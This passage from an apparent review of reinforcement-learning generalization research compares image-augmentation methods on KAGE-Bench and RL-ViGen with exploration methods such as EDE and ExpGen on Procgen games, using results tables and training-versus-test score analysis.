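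| Change at test | PPO | RAD with coloured boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Black background becomes random noise | −1,979 | −304 |
| Black background becomes purple | −1,489 | −261 |
| Seven shapes identical to the player appear | −618 | −191 |
| Four lights appear | −757 | −535 |
| Image becomes brighter | −632 | −323 |
| All hues shift by 180 degrees | −856 | −683 |
| A glow appears in the centre | −1,071 | −577 |
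| Platforms change from cyan to red | −280 | −605 |

RAD did better than PPO in seven of the eight pairs, but its performance still dropped sharply at test. Its agents completed every training run, with returns of about −10 to −13. At test, they succeeded in 34% of runs with the seven lookalike shapes, compared with 6% for PPO. Their success rate was 23% with the four lights, compared with 4% for PPO, and 3% with the shifted hues, compared with 1%.

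RAD may lead partly because it learned more reliably. PPO's average success in training was between 60% and 95% in these pairs, which suggests that some of its runs never learned the game. The two methods also used different software, so the coloured boxes may not explain the whole difference.

The exception was the change in platform colour, where the success rate was 32% with PPO but 4% with RAD. This may be because the coloured boxes teach an agent to ignore unfamiliar blocks of colour, which helps when the sky changes colour but hurts when the ground does.

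Four other methods failed to learn the game, with success rates of about 1% even in training. They were RAD with random crops, DrQ, SVEA and CURL, which trains the encoder to match two views of the same image. Cherepanov and colleagues blame changes to the position of objects on the screen. The agent uses those positions to judge its distance from a cliff and to time its jumps. In their sample images, a crop sometimes removes the player entirely.

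The two versions of RAD provide good evidence for this explanation, because both use PPO and differ only in how they alter the images. The evidence is weaker for CURL, DrQ and SVEA, because they also differ from PPO in learning from stored experience, which can itself cause problems in procedurally generated games. *A Study of Off-Policy Learning in Environments with Procedural Content Generation* reports that several additions to DQN that help on Atari games do not help on Procgen.

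### The RL-ViGen protocol

The same kinds of image alteration do much better in simulated control tasks. *RL-ViGen* (2023) introduced a benchmark for visual generalization that includes walking robots, robot arms, indoor navigation and driving. In earlier comparisons, a difference in score could come from the underlying learning algorithm, because the methods had been built on different ones. SVEA and SRM (which alters images in the frequency domain) used SAC, while PIE-G (which uses a pretrained image encoder) was based on DDPG. To address this, *RL-ViGen* put eight methods, including these three and SGQN, into one framework for training and testing.

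Park and colleagues compared nine methods in 2026 using the benchmark's test protocol. They trained all the agents on clean images, then tested them on seven kinds of visual change. The table gives average returns on six Control Suite tasks and four robot-arm tasks.

| Method | Control Suite | Robot arms |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | 778 | 132 |
| SRM | 752 | 92 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
| SimGRL | 710 | 40 |
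| HRSSM | 663 | 45 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 41 |
| Dr. G | 624 | 54 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |

VIGOR, SRM and SVEA took the first three places in both the Control Suite and the robot-arm tasks, and all three use strong image alterations in training. These alterations are not enough on their own, though. SimGRL also blends photographs into its training images, but it dropped from fourth place in the Control Suite to eighth on the robot arms.

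How a method uses altered images also matters. VIGOR applies strong alterations to only half of each training batch. When Park and colleagues applied them to the whole batch, the Control Suite score was 48% of VIGOR's.

These nine methods do not all use the same learning algorithm, so some differences in the table have little to do with visual robustness. The fairest comparison is between VIGOR and TD-MPC2, because VIGOR extends TD-MPC2. Park and colleagues also added VIGOR's components to DreamerV3, another agent that plans with a learned model, and DreamerV3's scores under visual changes improved too.

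SVEA's results show how much a method's ranking depends on the task. It ranked third of nine in the Control Suite, where its agents learned well from altered images, but it never learned to play KAGE-Bench's platform game.

### What a higher Procgen score can show

KAGE-Bench changes only the game's appearance, so a higher test score means that the agent either learned the game better or copes better with the new appearance. A new Procgen level also has a new layout. In CoinRun, the agent will nearly always have seen a new level's background before, but not its layout.

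New levels break chance pairings between backgrounds and level length, so an agent that relied on those pairings should do worse. An agent that had memorised layouts, or had never learned to time its jumps properly, would also do worse, so a low score does not show which of these is the cause. When Ko and Ok used one background for both training and test levels, agents still lost a quarter of their score on average in new layouts.

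Prioritized level replay and PPG both raise Procgen scores without addressing appearance. Prioritized replay has the agent practise more on levels where it still seems to have something to learn. PPG was designed to learn from less experience, and it even trains its policy encoder to predict values. Prioritized replay gained 28 points over PPO and PPG gained 52, while mixreg, which blends images, gained 15.

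The Ninja results are a more specific reason for caution. Raileanu and Fergus used Ninja to explain how a background can mislead the value function, so DAAC and IDAAC should have a clear lead there if this were the main problem. Both scored 6.8 on new levels, compared with 5.9 for PPO, 6.6 for PPG and 7.2 for prioritized replay. The differences among the methods that improved on PPO are about as large as the variation between runs.

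Test scores are easier to interpret alongside training scores. Zisselman and colleagues report that PPO and IDAAC both scored 5.6 on new levels of Maze. PPO had scored 9.1 on its training mazes, so it learned them well but generalized badly. IDAAC had scored only 6.4 in training, so its main problem was learning the game. IDAAC's generalization gap was much smaller, but it was no better at solving new mazes.

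In Plunder, IDAAC scored 23.3 on new levels and PPO scored 7.8. Their training scores were 24.6 and 9.4, so both had small gaps between training and new levels, and nearly all of IDAAC's advantage was already present in training. A simpler explanation than less reliance on misleading scenery is that IDAAC learned the game better, though less reliance on scenery could have helped it to learn.

### Better exploration as a rival explanation

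Jiang and colleagues argue that agents generalize badly partly because they explore too little in training. They first show this in a grid of 25 squares with no images. The agent always starts in a corner four steps from the goal during training, then starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal at test.

They compared two ways of exploring. Both agents store an estimated Q-value for every action in every square. One usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally a random one. The other adds a bonus to the Q-values of actions it has rarely tried in that square, much as DrAC's bandit favours rarely used alterations.

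Both agents soon found the best route from the training corner. From the test corner, the second agent reliably found it, while the first did much worse and its results varied widely over 100 runs. The second agent had learned about squares it didn't need in training. Since the grid has no scenery, visual overfitting cannot explain the first agent's poor results.

Something similar can happen in Procgen, where a small mistake in a new level may put an agent in a situation it rarely met in training. Cobbe and colleagues note that exploration plays some role in every Procgen game. Eight become hard exploration problems when the agent trains on a single difficult level.

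To explore in image-based games, Jiang and colleagues developed a method called EDE. It has several value predictors, each of which estimates a range of possible returns instead of a single average. If θ_ij is predictor i's estimate of the j-th point in that range, the uncertainty that more experience could remove is

σ²_epi = average over j of the variance of θ_ij across predictors.

The agent picks the action with the highest Q + φ · σ_epi, where φ controls how strongly it explores. σ_epi leaves out variation that the predictors agree on. For example, the two Ninja opening frames look alike without their backgrounds but have different values. The agent can't learn which level it is in through more practice, so it has no reason to keep exploring there.

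Two methods that explored according to total uncertainty had worked well on Atari but did worse than ordinary DQN on Procgen. Exploring according to σ_epi alone did better than both DQN and QR-DQN, which also predicts a range of returns.

The full EDE method's median score was almost three times QR-DQN's. It also beat IDAAC on the median and on the mean of the middle half of the results, but the two had about the same overall mean. Because QR-DQN already predicts a range of returns, most of EDE's improvement over it probably comes from exploration, though EDE may also have learned its training levels better. Jiang and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the DAAC paper, do not claim that exploration is the only way to improve generalization.

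### Exploring when the policies disagree

Zisselman and colleagues make a stronger argument against relying on invariance alone. They consider a version of Maze in which the walls and the goal are invisible. The image contains almost nothing an agent could overfit to, but an agent with memory can still feel its way around, work out which training maze it is in and recall the route. They trained such an agent on 128 mazes. It solved 85% of them but did about as well as a random policy on new ones, so hiding the walls and goal doesn't prevent memorisation.

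The ExpGen method trains one policy only to explore. The policy's reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current image and a similar earlier image from the same episode, so reaching places that look new increases the reward. After training on 200 levels, this policy's exploration score was 1.7% lower in new mazes than in training mazes. The equivalent drop for an agent trained on the game's own reward was 38.8%. In Jumper, the drops were 8.5% for the exploration policy and 27.5% for the agent trained on the game's reward. In Miner, they were 4.3% and 13.1%.

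ExpGen also trains ten ordinary policies on the game's reward. At test time, it follows them when enough of them choose the same action. When they disagree, it switches to the exploring policy for a random number of steps, so that it may reach a place where they agree again. The table shows scores on new levels, with ExpGen's ten policies trained by either PPO or IDAAC.

| Game | PPO | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
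|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Climber | 5.4 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |

Exploration made the largest difference in Maze and Heist, where IDAAC had helped little. IDAAC did much better than ExpGen with PPO in BigFish and Plunder. Combining the two methods kept most of the benefits of both, which suggests that they correct different weaknesses.

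ExpGen needs 11 trained networks, so it uses far more computation than a single PPO agent. An earlier method, LEEP, also trains several policies but acts more randomly when they disagree. It scored 6.6 in Maze and 4.5 in Heist, which suggests that purposeful exploration matters as well as having several policies. Adding the exploration reward to a single agent's ordinary reward improved on PPO in Maze, but less than ExpGen did.

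### Weighing the two explanations

Ko and Ok trained and tested agents with a single background. The agents' scores still fell by 30% in new mazes, 54% in new Heist levels and 48% in new BigFish levels. Unfamiliar or misleading backgrounds can't explain these losses, so in the mazes and Heist the evidence favours memorised layouts and poor exploration as explanations. Because BigFish scores fell even when the background stayed the same, IDAAC's large lead in that game is not good evidence that it had learned to ignore backgrounds.

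Visual overfitting may matter more in Climber, Jumper and Ninja, where Ko and Ok's agents lost more on new levels after training on varied backgrounds.

An agent that always takes the same route sees the same scenery at each stage and can use it to judge its progress. Wider exploration could prevent this. But it would not break a link between theme and level length, such as desert levels being long, because exploring a level does not change its length.

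Swapping the themes of long and short levels would therefore help to separate the explanations, but none of these comparisons includes such a swap.

ExpGen scores three times as high as PPO in Heist, although nothing in the training of its ten PPO policies discourages them from using backgrounds. When the policies disagree, ExpGen explores. If they have learned different misleading cues, this can raise the score without reducing any policy's reliance on backgrounds. But if all ten have learned the same cue, they will agree on the wrong action and ExpGen will take it.
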